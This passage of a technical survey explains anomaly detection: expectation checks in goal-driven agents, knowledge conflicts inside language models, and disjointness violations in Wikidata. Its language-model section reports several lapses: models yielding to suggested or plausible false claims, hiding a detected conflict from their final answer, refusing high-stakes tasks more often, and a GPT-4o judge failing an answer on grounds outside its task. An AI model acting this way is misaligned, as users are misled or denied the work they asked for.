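2. Sail from A to a canal lock.
3. Sail from the lock to B.
4. Light B, which requires a charged battery at B.

The boat has just completed step 2. The five kinds of expectation tell it to check the following:

- **Immediate expectations** are the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next. The boat checks only that it is at the lock.
- **State expectations** are the whole state that the agent projects from its starting beliefs and its actions so far. The boat checks everything it believes about the harbour, including a third beacon, C, that has no role in the plan.
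- **Informed expectations** are the accumulated effects of all actions so far, minus those that later actions undid. The boat checks that it is at the lock, that A is lit and that A's cabinet is open.
- **Regression expectations** come from working backwards from the goals. At each step the agent removes what the action will achieve and adds what it requires. Having A and B lit at the end requires that A is lit now, that B's battery is charged and that the boat is at the lock.
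- **Goldilocks expectations** also come from working backwards, but from all the effects that the plan will have accumulated by its end, not from the goals. The boat checks the same facts as under regression, plus A's open cabinet.

Now suppose that one of four things happened while the boat was sailing to the lock.

| Expectations | A goes out | B's battery goes flat | A's cabinet blows shut | C goes out |
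| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | Missed | Missed | No alarm | No alarm |
| State | Detected | Detected | Needless alarm | Needless alarm |
| Informed | Detected | Missed | Needless alarm | No alarm |
| Regression | Detected | Detected | No alarm | No alarm |
| Goldilocks | Detected | Detected | Needless alarm | No alarm |

With immediate expectations, the boat would never detect that A had gone out. It would light B and stop, wrongly believing that it had succeeded. The flat battery is less serious, since the boat would detect it at B when checking the preconditions of step 4, but by then it would have wasted the trip. State expectations detect both failures, but they also raise an alarm whenever anything in the harbour changes.

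Dannenhauer and Munoz-Avila, in *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments* (2015), looked for a way to check the whole course of a plan without checking the complete state. Informed expectations do this on the assumption that whatever the agent has brought about will matter later. This assumption can be too broad, as with the closed cabinet, or too narrow, as with the flat battery, which the plan relied on but did not charge.

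Regression makes no mistakes in this example. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues point out that its conditions are minimal, because without any one of them a later action becomes impossible or a goal fails. *Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* proves a related guarantee for actions that take time. If the regression expectations hold at some moment, the rest of the plan will achieve the goals, provided the action model is right and nothing else interferes.

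But regression requires a complete plan and known goals. Some planners break a task such as "do the evening round" into steps without specifying which results of those steps are the goals. Goldilocks expectations suit that case, and informed expectations work even if the agent plans as it acts. Regression expectations can also become obsolete when the plan changes. If the lock closes and the boat has to take another route, the old expectations don't cover whether the new route is clear.

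When there is noise, the agent should predict a range instead of an exact value, as with the rain gauges. In an example from *Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations*, a rover starts with 10 units of fuel and burns between 0.9 and 1.1 units per unit of time. After driving north for two units of time, it should have between 7.8 and 8.2 units left. Only a reading outside that range would be a discrepancy.

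When actions have several possible outcomes, detecting anomalies again requires a threshold, as in the statistical definition. If a fact is necessary after one of two equally likely outcomes but not the other, it gets a weight of 0.5. One version of regression raises an alarm when any fact with a weight of at least 0.5 is false. A lower threshold would detect more threats to the plan but also raise more needless alarms.

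An agent can also have expectations about its own reasoning, called *metacognitive expectations*. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a mechanical fault that makes it stop much sooner than expected. The car detects the discrepancy but cannot explain it. This violates the expectation that its explanation step will produce an explanation for every discrepancy it finds, which gives the car a reason to suspect its model of the brakes. In 2019, experts still had to write such expectations by hand.

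### When looking has a price

Broad expectations cost more than needless alarms if the agent has to pay to look. The boat cannot see beacon A from the lock, so it would have to sail back or use a long-range sensor. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, define the *guiding sensing problem* for such cases. The input is a model of the actions, a partly known starting state, a set of possible goals, and a cost for checking each fact. A solution is a sequence of actions and checks in which:

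- each action's preconditions hold when the agent performs it;
- the goal that the agent is pursuing at the end holds;
- the agent checks every effect of an action before taking the next one;
- the total cost of checking is as low as possible.

This problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input, including all the outlier problems in the previous section. The proof starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether some plan reaches a goal in at most k actions. It gives each action an extra effect with a checking cost of 1 and sets the cost of all other checks to 0. The agent has to check every effect, so the total cost equals the number of actions, and a method that always minimised the cost would also find the shortest plan.

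Dannenhauer and colleagues observe that ideal sensing would require an agent to know which unseen fact was about to change and to check it immediately afterwards. In a world that changes unpredictably, even unlimited computing power would not make this possible, so they tested simpler strategies in two simulated worlds. In Marsworld, an agent makes a signal by activating beacons, flares and fires, which can fail without the agent's knowledge. In Blockscraft, it builds a ten-block tower while unseen players add and remove blocks. Observing nearby objects and the top two blocks of each tower has no sensing cost, and each other check has a cost of 1.

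In the first experiment, with 1,000 random scenarios per world, the agents stopped as soon as they believed they had reached their goal. Those with immediate expectations usually stopped too early because they had not noticed that earlier work had been undone. Agents with informed expectations reached all their goals, and did so with much less effort than agents that checked everything they believed, which also reached all of theirs.

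In the second experiment, the agents also checked the goal before stopping and continued if it was not met, so all of them eventually succeeded. The researchers varied how often the agents checked their informed expectations. The table gives the average cost as a percentage of the cost of checking everything.

| Strategy | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate expectations | 15.7 | 16.0 |
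| Informed, after every action | 9.6 | 20.4 |
| Informed, every 2 actions | 5.1 | 11.5 |
| Informed, every 5 actions | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Informed, every 10 actions | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Informed, every 20 actions | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Informed, only when the goal seems complete | 15.1 | 13.3 |

Checking every five actions used the fewest resources in both worlds. Agents that checked more often spent resources looking at things that had rarely changed, while those that checked less often kept believing, in many cases, they had finished when they had not. But resource use was most predictable in both worlds when agents checked after every action, which could matter to an agent with a fixed energy budget.

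Dannenhauer and colleagues chose the interval of five by trying several in two small worlds that changed quickly, so it may not be best elsewhere. They expect faster-changing worlds to need more frequent checks. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to observe it to learn how fast things change.

### Anomalies that are not problems

Even a real discrepancy may not need a response. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a roommate who unexpectedly plays loud music. The music is an anomaly both for someone studying for an exam and for someone doing laundry, but it is a problem only for the person studying.

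In their formal definition, a discrepancy d is a problem if three conditions hold. First, d restricts one of the agent's goals, meaning no plan can achieve that goal without eliminating d. Second, the agent has an explanation that traces d to a root cause. Third, the agent did not intend that cause. This is a stricter test than whether the current plan still works. If the boat finds its channel blocked but can reach B by another route, its plan has failed, but the blockage is not a problem under this definition.

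Kondrakunta and colleagues compared an agent that responds only to problems with one that tries to fix every anomaly and one that ignores them all. In one simulation, an underwater vehicle clears mines before six ships cross a harbour. It expects mines in two known areas, so mines elsewhere are anomalies, but only those in the shipping lane are problems. When time was short, the selective agent got two more ships across in the denser minefields than the agent that cleared every mine it met. With a longer head start, all the agents finished their intended clearing, so skipping harmless mines no longer helped.

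In the other simulation, the agent runs an institution whose employees sometimes object to new policies. Settling an objection costs money, and ignoring it lowers reputation. The agent that settled every objection was slightly ahead for a while, but it ran out of money after about 140 policies and its reputation began to fall. The selective agent settled only objections with an intensity of 35 or more out of 100 and ended with the best reputation.

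However, the designers helped the selective agent. Under the simulation's rules, ignoring an objection lowers reputation by 0.34 points at an intensity of 34, by 0.70 at 35 and by 15 at 100, so the penalty jumps at exactly the threshold the designers gave the agent. They also wrote its explanations for the minefield by hand. The experiments show that an agent with limited time or money benefits from knowing which anomalies matter, but they do not test whether it can work this out for itself.

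The definition also depends on whose goals count. A mine outside the shipping lane is no problem for an agent that only protects ships in the lane, but a harbour authority would want to know about it. The agent can reasonably leave the mine alone and still report it, but to do so it must decide separately whether to record an anomaly and whether to act on it.

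## Language models: detecting conflict with beliefs that are not written down

The approaches in the last three sections all need somebody to write knowledge down, as rules for a circuit, defaults about birds or the effects of an agent's actions. A language model may not need this, because it picks up facts about subjects such as ports, diseases and film directors during training. It is a neural network that learns to predict text from a large share of what people have published. If a user shows it the reports that place one ship in Rotterdam and Singapore an hour apart, it may point out the problem even though nobody has given it the distance or a speed limit. On this view, training gives the model many implicit beliefs, and an observation can contradict them just as it can contradict a written rule.

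Researchers call a clash between what a model learned in training and what its input says a *knowledge conflict*. Many of them also use the term more broadly, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds:

- In a *context-memory conflict*, the input contradicts what the model learned in training, which researchers call its memory.
- In an *inter-context conflict*, two parts of the input contradict each other, such as two documents that a search has returned.
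- In an *intra-memory conflict*, the model's memory contradicts itself, so the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of one question.

A context-memory conflict corresponds to an observation that contradicts the knowledge base K. In an inter-context conflict, two observations contradict each other, whatever K contains. In an intra-memory conflict, K itself is inconsistent, so the logical definition of an anomaly no longer applies.

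Nobody checks training data for consistency, so we should expect intra-memory conflicts. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created some deliberately in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They further trained four small models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as where the person went to university. They trained a second copy of each model on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, confidence in the answer rose in both copies until about layer 40. It then fell in the copy trained on conflicting biographies as the competing answer gained probability, whereas in classical logic the contradiction would have caused an explosion, making every statement provable.

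### Finding a belief and contradicting it

A researcher can read a rule in a knowledge base but has to infer a language model's beliefs from its answers. The usual method is to ask the model a question without giving it a document and treat the answer as its belief. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asks once and lets the model abstain. A single answer may be a lucky guess, so other researchers use stricter tests. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fact only if the model answers a pair of questions correctly, for example yes to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and no to "Is London the capital of France?". *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) requires the model to give the same answer to several paraphrased prompts and to reject the alternative, because models tend to agree with whatever view a question suggests. It treats the beliefs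 that pass this test as a lower bound on what the model believes.

The next step is to write an input that contradicts the belief. Early studies replaced a name in an existing passage. Newer ones often have a second language model write a whole passage around the false answer. Sun and colleagues also vary how believable the passage is. For example, if a model believes that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to an alien dance party.

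In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) turned wrong answers to exam questions into social-media posts, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. They started with 150 questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

### Does the conflict register inside the model?

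A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's *hidden state*. Researchers test whether a layer's hidden states carry information about a conflict by training a *probe*, a simple classifier whose only input is those hidden states. If the probe can distinguish conflicting inputs from consistent ones, the information is present at that layer.

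Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes to detect inter-context conflicts. They assembled 5,781 examples of six types, including misinformation, facts that change over time, and different people or things with the same name. They then paired conflicting inputs with consistent versions and trained a separate probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model. For most types of conflict, the AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle-to-late layers. Conflicts over dates and shared names became detectable earliest, which Yang and colleagues attribute to explicit markers in the text, while misinformation and faulty reasoning became detectable in later layers. They found similar trends in a second model, GPT-OSS-20B.

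Despite this internal signal, the same Llama model answered only 20% to 28% of the questions correctly when the evidence conflicted. The best scores among seven models were 68% for facts that change over time, 62% for misinformation and 44% for faulty reasoning. One cause was a bias towards whichever passage came first. When Llama summarised passages about different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the evidence's influence on the summary, although there were about three passages on average. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the hidden states to balance the passages' influence, accuracy on facts that change over time rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. A system that merges each report into its beliefs on arrival favours earlier reports in much the same way.

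A model can detect a conflict between two passages by comparing them, without consulting any belief of its own. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also covers conflicts with a model's memory, meaning what it learned in training. The study tested three models that reason step by step about images and text. An *objective* conflict is a contradiction between sources, such as the text and the model's memory. An *effective* conflict arises when the model relies on incompatible facts at some step of its reasoning. All the inputs contained objective conflicts, but effective conflicts arose in only 78% to 90% of them, depending on the model.

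Tang and colleagues' probes detected effective conflicts at individual tokens with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, but an alarm built on them would be unreliable. In one reported test, the probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens involve a conflict, which is typical of these models, about four in five alarms would be false.

Combining the signals from a whole chain of reasoning worked much better. In two of the models, the probe then correctly classified every sample in which text contradicted memory. But it only had to distinguish between types of conflict, so the result doesn't measure how often it would flag an input with no conflict.

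*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) measures the competing beliefs themselves. It defines a belief by its role in guiding the model's response, whether or not the model "holds it true" in some further sense. In the main task, a false claim, such as that New York is the capital of France, precedes the question, and the model reasons before it answers. The researchers insert hidden states from this reasoning into a second run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the continuation mentions Paris or New York.

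The *dominance* of a belief is the share of the examined hidden states that produce a mention of it. Subtracting the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one gives a score between −1 and 1, which is positive when the true answer is more dominant. The table gives the median scores over 300 questions.

| Text before the question | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.61 | 0.45 |
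| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| The false claim, with no source | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | 0.20 | −0.40 |

A false claim shifted the balance much more than a neutral mention of the same city, so the measure does not just count words in the prompt. The balance also affected the answers. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues artificially strengthened the belief a model had not chosen, its preference moved in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases.

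They also tested whether models can predict the strength of their own beliefs. After 30 labelled examples, the models had to predict whether a belief's dominance would be low, medium or high in new cases. They were right 42% to 54% of the time, against 33% by chance. Each model predicted its own scores better than the other model's, which suggests that it was not relying only on clues in the text. However, predictions this inaccurate are of little practical use for monitoring.

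The best evidence that conflict itself has an effect comes from a conflict score that is high when both beliefs are strong and about equal in strength. When the prompt told Llama to trust the user in case of conflict, it adopted the false claim in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When the prompt told it to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the claim in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. Llama therefore followed instructions about conflicts more closely when the measured conflict was greater.

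Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would require further analysis of the model's internals. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about earlier research. Experimenters had made models follow their input or their memory by editing internal representations, but this left open whether an unedited model uses those representations to choose. The evidence that conflicts leave a trace inside models is therefore stronger than the evidence that models use that trace.

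### Does the answer mention the conflict?

A contradiction that appears only in a model's hidden states does not help the user. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues reported how often five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) disclose such contradictions. Each prompt combined a multiple-choice question with a document that supported a wrong answer, and the model had to give a short justification and a letter. Another language model judged whether the justification, or the reasoning before it, pointed out the conflict. The questions came from a set by Luo and colleagues and from two older benchmarks.

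Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 flagged it most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which many chat interfaces hide by default, than in the justification. Claude mentioned it more often in the justification, so monitoring only its reasoning would have missed conflicts that it later reported.

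Responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was to follow the document without comment. In some cases, mostly with Gemini and Qwen, the response pointed out the conflict but still gave the document's wrong answer.

Luo and colleagues also set more realistic tasks, such as using the faulty document to update a personal blog or draft an official leaflet. Claude refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error. All five models disclosed fewer conflicts when the document was more plausible. They flagged nearly all the conflicts in the least plausible documents but only about a quarter in the most plausible ones. This is a serious weakness in an anomaly detector, because people are most likely to need help with plausible errors.

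The models rated the documents' plausibility themselves, and experts might have rated it differently. The models had no special instructions, and asking them to look for errors might have raised the disclosure rate. But unprompted disclosure matters too, because a user who doesn't suspect a document has no reason to ask.

When a fact has changed since a model was trained, a conflict between new information and the model's beliefs is a sign of novelty. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested models on stable and recently changed facts from Wikidata, a public database. The models mentioned the passage of time when a fact had changed and almost never when it had not, but this distinction rarely affected their final answers. Smaller models seldom detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but failed to act on it.

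*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) describes a similar gap in assistants that store conflicting information about a user's preferences. They were more reliable at detecting the conflict than at asking the question that would have settled it.

### Which side does the answer follow?

Two early benchmarks seemed to give opposite results when a document contradicted a model's memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models often kept to their memory, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models readily followed the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the first study and followed it about 96% of the time in the second.

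Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the documents. Longpre and colleagues replaced only a name in each passage, so the other details still fitted the original name. A passage might name the wrong director of a film and then describe the right director's career. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer throughout. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly, and the models had also changed a great deal between 2021 and 2024.

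Jeripity Venkata tested two other differences between studies: whether the model has already given an answer, and what the prompt tells it to do. The experiments used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and a "document" of one false sentence. In one condition, the model saw the sentence along with the question. In another, it first answered from memory and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

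| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False sentence with the question | 99 | 98 | 98 | 85 | 96 |
| After the model's own answer | 85 | 84 | 96 | 73 | 53 |
| Told to use only the document | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 8 | 6 | 12 | 51 | 71 |

The instruction made the largest difference. The results also suggest that a model's tendency to follow false statements depends on the setting. DeepSeek followed the false sentence least often after giving its own answer, but most often when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge.

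The models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, so in many cases it did not contradict a true belief. Ignorance does not fully explain the results, because when the false sentence came with the question, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time even for the best-known third of subjects. Familiarity mattered more when a model had already answered before seeing the false sentence. In that case, Claude gave the false answer for 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of well-known ones.

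Sun and colleagues studied the effect of the task more systematically, using six models and keeping the underlying facts the same throughout. When asked to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 was right 89% of the time if the accompanying passage agreed with its belief, 72% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34% if the passage contradicted it plausibly.

When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it agreed with the model's belief. The source that the model should have ignored, whether passage or memory, therefore interfered with its answers. Conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. Most earlier studies had tested only question answering about a passage, and Sun and colleagues argue that differences in task explain much of the disagreement between findings.

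By contrast, Jeripity Venkata's models always followed the document when told to. But the false sentences were usually believable, because each replaced the right name with a wrong one from the same category.

Wording also affects whether a model accepts a false claim. Du and colleagues expressed false claims in 19 ways and analysed 16 models with up to 30 billion parameters. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, while reports of somebody else's belief were less so. These differences are reasonable, but a tone suited to small children was also among the most persuasive, although it adds no evidence. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to accept fewer false claims, with some exceptions.

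### What happens when a prompt asks for a check

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to check a document before using it. Lai and Huang tested this in November 2026 with 3,629 questions about news events and six models, most of them from 2025. For each question, they had a language model write a true passage, a false one and one that did not contain the answer. Half the events took place before the models' training data ended and half afterwards.

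The baseline prompt included an instruction to give the answer the model believed correct if the passage contradicted its knowledge. GPT-5.1 still adopted the false answer for 43% of the older events and 92% of the newer ones. The rate was higher for newer events because the models usually had no belief for the passage to contradict. Without a passage, they could answer only 1% to 10% of the questions about these events.

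The "verify" prompt asked the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and then to answer from it or abstain. On the older events, this prompt raised the share of false answers that GPT-5.1 adopted from 43% to 75%, and the share that o4-mini adopted from 34% to 87%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell from 92% to 63%, mostly because it abstained.

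The prompt had asked for a check, but it also gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge. A well-written false passage can pass a check for relevance and internal consistency, and the prompt then lets the model ignore what it knows. To separate the two effects, Lai and Huang tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 of the newer questions, this prompt produced the most false answers in each of the five models tested. Adding the check reduced the number, though only slightly in some models, so the priority rule was the main problem.

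Another prompt warned the model that the passage might be misleading and told it to prioritize its own knowledge. On the older events, this prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the verify prompt had displaced, depending on the model. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline. But on the newer events, o4-mini still adopted 75% of the false answers, because a warning helps little when the model has no relevant belief to use instead. Prioritizing memory can also fail when the memory is out of date, as when Google's Gemini 3 refused to accept the current date.

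### The objection that nobody can list the beliefs

A defender of explicit knowledge bases can object that a language model does not detect contradictions in the strict sense. Reiter's method backs each conflict set with a proof. A language model can offer an explanation, but Luo and colleagues' results show that it may leave out a conflict that the model mentioned in its reasoning. A probe's alarm depends on a threshold and proves no more than an alarm from a statistical detector.

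No one can list all of a language model's beliefs. Sun and colleagues' filter covers only questions that somebody thought to ask, and it discards those on which the model's answers vary. Pham and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can also learn both sides of a contradiction, in which case there may be no single belief to find.

If a correct and complete solver finds no contradiction between an observation and a knowledge base, the two are consistent. When a language model reports no conflict, the result is harder to interpret because the model's beliefs are not listed. The model may have no belief on the subject, it may have one that it did not use when processing the observation, or it may have detected the conflict without reporting it. The studies above contain examples of all three.

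A designer can also delete a rule from a knowledge base, but a language model may fail to set a belief aside when told to. Sun and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o had to judge only whether an answer matched a reference answer. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The other answer also said yes, but it repeated a false passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, which would be a useful objection in many settings but was not part of this task. Such errors are a reason for some caution about the figures in this section, since Luo and colleagues and Lai and Huang both used language models as judges. Lai and Huang found that a second model agreed with theirs on 92% of a sample of 200 responses.

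The main reply to the objection is that language models cover subjects for which nobody has written adequate rules. People have written rules for circuits and ship movements, but no comparable set for psychology, health, economics and the news. A rule-based detector would have missed most of the false documents in these studies because it would have had no relevant rules. A model that flags a third of them is useful by comparison, provided that nobody assumes the documents it doesn't flag are true. A proof is also only as reliable as the rules it uses, and Preece and Shinghal found that people make mistakes when they write rules.

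The two approaches can work together. The algorithm described earlier for repairing sets of natural-language claims already uses a language model's judgements to isolate a small group of conflicting claims, which a person could then check. Similarly, if a language model in a ship monitor flagged the Rotterdam–Singapore reports as conflicting, an engineer could ask which assumptions that judgement depends on, correct them where necessary, and add them to the knowledge base. A solver could then apply the same check to every later pair of reports.

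## What a system must believe before anything can contradict it

When a language model flags two ship reports as suspicious, an engineer who encodes this as rules has to write down what cannot happen. Facts alone are not enough, because purely positive statements never contradict each other, as Poole and Mackworth pointed out.

### One statement that makes a contradiction possible

Suppose a knowledge base contains three statements:

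1. The Anna is a tanker.
2. Every tanker is a cargo ship.
3. Every ferry is a passenger ship.

A camera then identifies the Anna as a ferry. Under the open-world assumption, the system concludes that the Anna is also a passenger ship and finds no contradiction, because no statement prevents a vessel from being both a tanker and a ferry. Adding the names of ten thousand other tankers would not change this. *Definition of Inconsistency*, a comment on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, makes the same point about RDF, a standard format for facts on the web. A file can give Bob's sex as both male and female without contradiction, because RDF has no way to express negation.

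Now add a fourth statement:

4. No cargo ship is a passenger ship.

Classes that cannot share a member are *disjoint*. Statements 1 and 2 entail that the Anna is a cargo ship, while the camera's report and statement 3 entail that it is a passenger ship. Statement 4 rules out its being both, so the report contradicts the knowledge base. Statement 4 also rules out a ship being both a tanker and a ferry, because any subclass of one disjoint class is disjoint from any subclass of the other.

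A class can fall under two disjoint classes without causing a contradiction, as long as it has no members. In *Declarative Evaluation of Ontologies with Rules*, Seipel, Baumeister and Prätor give the example of a printer ontology, a formal description of classes of printers and their relations. It places the printers from a joint venture between HP and Apple under both "HP laser printer" and "Apple laser printer", which are disjoint. The ontology is consistent only if no such printer exists. Recording the first one will produce a contradiction, even though the record is correct and the error is in the classes.

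### Ten million violations in Wikidata

Wikidata is a free knowledge base that volunteers edit, with more than 113 million items in August 2024. Its editors express disjointness by listing classes that together make up a larger class without overlapping. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) queried Wikidata for these lists and found 758, on 631 classes. A list of n classes gives n(n − 1)/2 disjoint pairs, and the 758 lists gave 7,027 in total.

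Most of the lists concern narrow classes, such as "first Monday of the month", but a few concern classes near the top of the hierarchy, which have many subclasses. "Abstract entity" has 1.3 million subclasses and "concrete object" has 2.8 million, so declaring them disjoint also makes about 3.7 trillion pairs of their subclasses disjoint.

Wikidata does not enforce disjointness, so editors can place a class under two disjoint classes. For each disjoint pair, Doğan and Patel-Schneider's program counted the subclasses and items that the two classes shared.

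| Result, late August 2024 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Disjoint pairs | 7,027 |
| Pairs with at least one class under both | 51 |
| Classes under both, added up over all pairs | 86,042 |
| Items belonging to both, added up over all pairs | 9,951,333 |
| Culprits | 14,480 |

The totals count an item again for each pair it violates, so fewer than ten million separate items may be involved.

If a class falls under two disjoint classes, everything below it does too. Doğan and Patel-Schneider therefore looked for the most general class in each group of affected classes and called it a *culprit*. For example, "bow" was under both "gun" and "draft weapon", and correcting it would very likely correct its 26 subclasses as well. On average, there were nearly 700 violations per culprit.

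More than 10,600 of the culprits had a common cause. Editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is information, and for the molecule that carries it. The class "gene" itself was only under "abstract entity" and violated nothing, but thousands of its subclasses were also under "concrete object". The proposed repair is to remove the links that make "gene" abstract. Doğan and Patel-Schneider conclude that at most 3,728 mistakes, one about genes and one for each of the 3,727 other culprits, account for all the violations. This assumes that one correction is enough for each culprit. They had not yet changed "gene" when they wrote, but they had tried a similar repair on "biological sequence", which was causing about 50,000 subclass violations.

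Other violations need different repairs, depending on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Proposed repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong link | "Linguistic rights activist" is under "social movement", although an activist is a person | Remove the link |
| Ambiguous name | "Food waste" can mean wasted food or the act of wasting it | Split the class or choose one meaning |
| Exception | Lakes are under "natural object", but some lakes are artificial | Create a separate class for natural lakes |
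| False disjointness | "Aircraft" and "watercraft" are disjoint, but some aircraft operate from water | Remove the disjointness statement |
| Empty class | "Abnormal number" cannot have any members | Mark the class as empty |

Statement 4 in the ship example is also false, because some ferries carry both lorries and passengers. Disjointness statements make errors detectable, but because this one is false, a correct report of such a ferry would contradict the knowledge base.

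To prevent new violations, Doğan and Patel-Schneider suggest warning editors as they work, which at the time required an optional plug-in. They also propose a faster query service, a simpler way to declare classes disjoint, and a tool that shows volunteers each culprit along with possible fixes. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026) describes an automated way to fix several violations at once, by grouping those that involve overlapping facts and sending the largest group to a repair program. *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology*, a 2025 WikidataCon talk, still listed disjointness violations among the problems.

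The study could find only violations of the disjointness statements in the 758 lists. Occupations should be disjoint from "human", for example, since a profession is not a person, but Doğan and Patel-Schneider note that not all such separations appear in Wikidata. A part of Wikidata without violations may therefore be free of errors, or it may just lack disjointness statements. Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2025) write in *Wikidata as a Challenge for Rule Systems* that the queries may also have missed a few violations because they followed only the usual links between classes. A system that applied all the relevant rules would find these.

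### Contradictions that need several statements

Some contradictions appear only when a system combines statements that are believable on their own. Ma, Zhang and Lu (2009), in *A State-based Knowledge Representation Approach for Information Logical Inconsistency Detection*, study this problem in warning systems, which collect reports from many sources during emergencies. One of their examples is a veteran of the First World War who died in 2006 at age 95. Together, these details imply that he was at most eight when the war ended. To detect the contradiction, a system also needs to know when the war took place and that small children did not fight in it.

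In another example, a system monitors three objects, A, B and C, each of which can change at a slow, medium or fast rate, so there are 27 combinations of rates. The table shows how many remain possible under different rules, before and after the system observes A changing at a medium rate.

| Rules | Before the observation | After observing that A is medium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27 | 9 |
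| A changes faster than B | 9 | 3 |
| B changes faster than C | 9 | 3 |
| Both rules | 1 | 0 |
| Both rules, and C changes faster than A | 0 | 0 |

The observation is consistent with each of the first two rules separately but not with both, because together they require A to be fast, B medium and C slow. The third rule is consistent with either of the first two, but no combination of speeds satisfies all three, so every observation would count as an anomaly. Checking a new rule against each existing rule separately is therefore not enough to keep a knowledge base consistent.

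Ma and colleagues first combine the rules, then check whether the observed values are among the combinations the rules allow. Handling rules about unrelated objects separately saves work. But thirty related objects with three possible rates each would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, and Ma and colleagues tested the method only on small worked examples.

### Observations that the system cannot describe

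A system may also have no beliefs about the thing it observes. In Ma and colleagues' example of a power station, 14 lookouts report whether their area is working normally, but the rules mention every lookout except lookout 9. When lookout 9 reports a fault, the method cannot check the report against the rules. It checks the report by other means and adds it to the knowledge base if it finds no problem. If that report is wrong, a later correct one may look anomalous.

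The system has a name for lookout 9, but detection is harder when it has no term for what it observes. Suppose a ship monitor recognises tankers, ferries, fishing boats and tugs, and an uncrewed survey boat enters the harbour. A classifier that has to choose one of the four types may record it as a fishing boat. That record is consistent with the knowledge base, so a solver finds no contradiction. If the classifier leaves the type blank instead, the system treats it as unknown under the open-world assumption, and the solver still finds no contradiction.

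The designer could add a rule that every vessel is a tanker, a ferry, a fishing boat or a tug. Evidence that the boat is none of these would then contradict the knowledge base. But this only works if the sensors can exclude all four types, and the rule treats the list as complete when the designer probably knows that it isn't.

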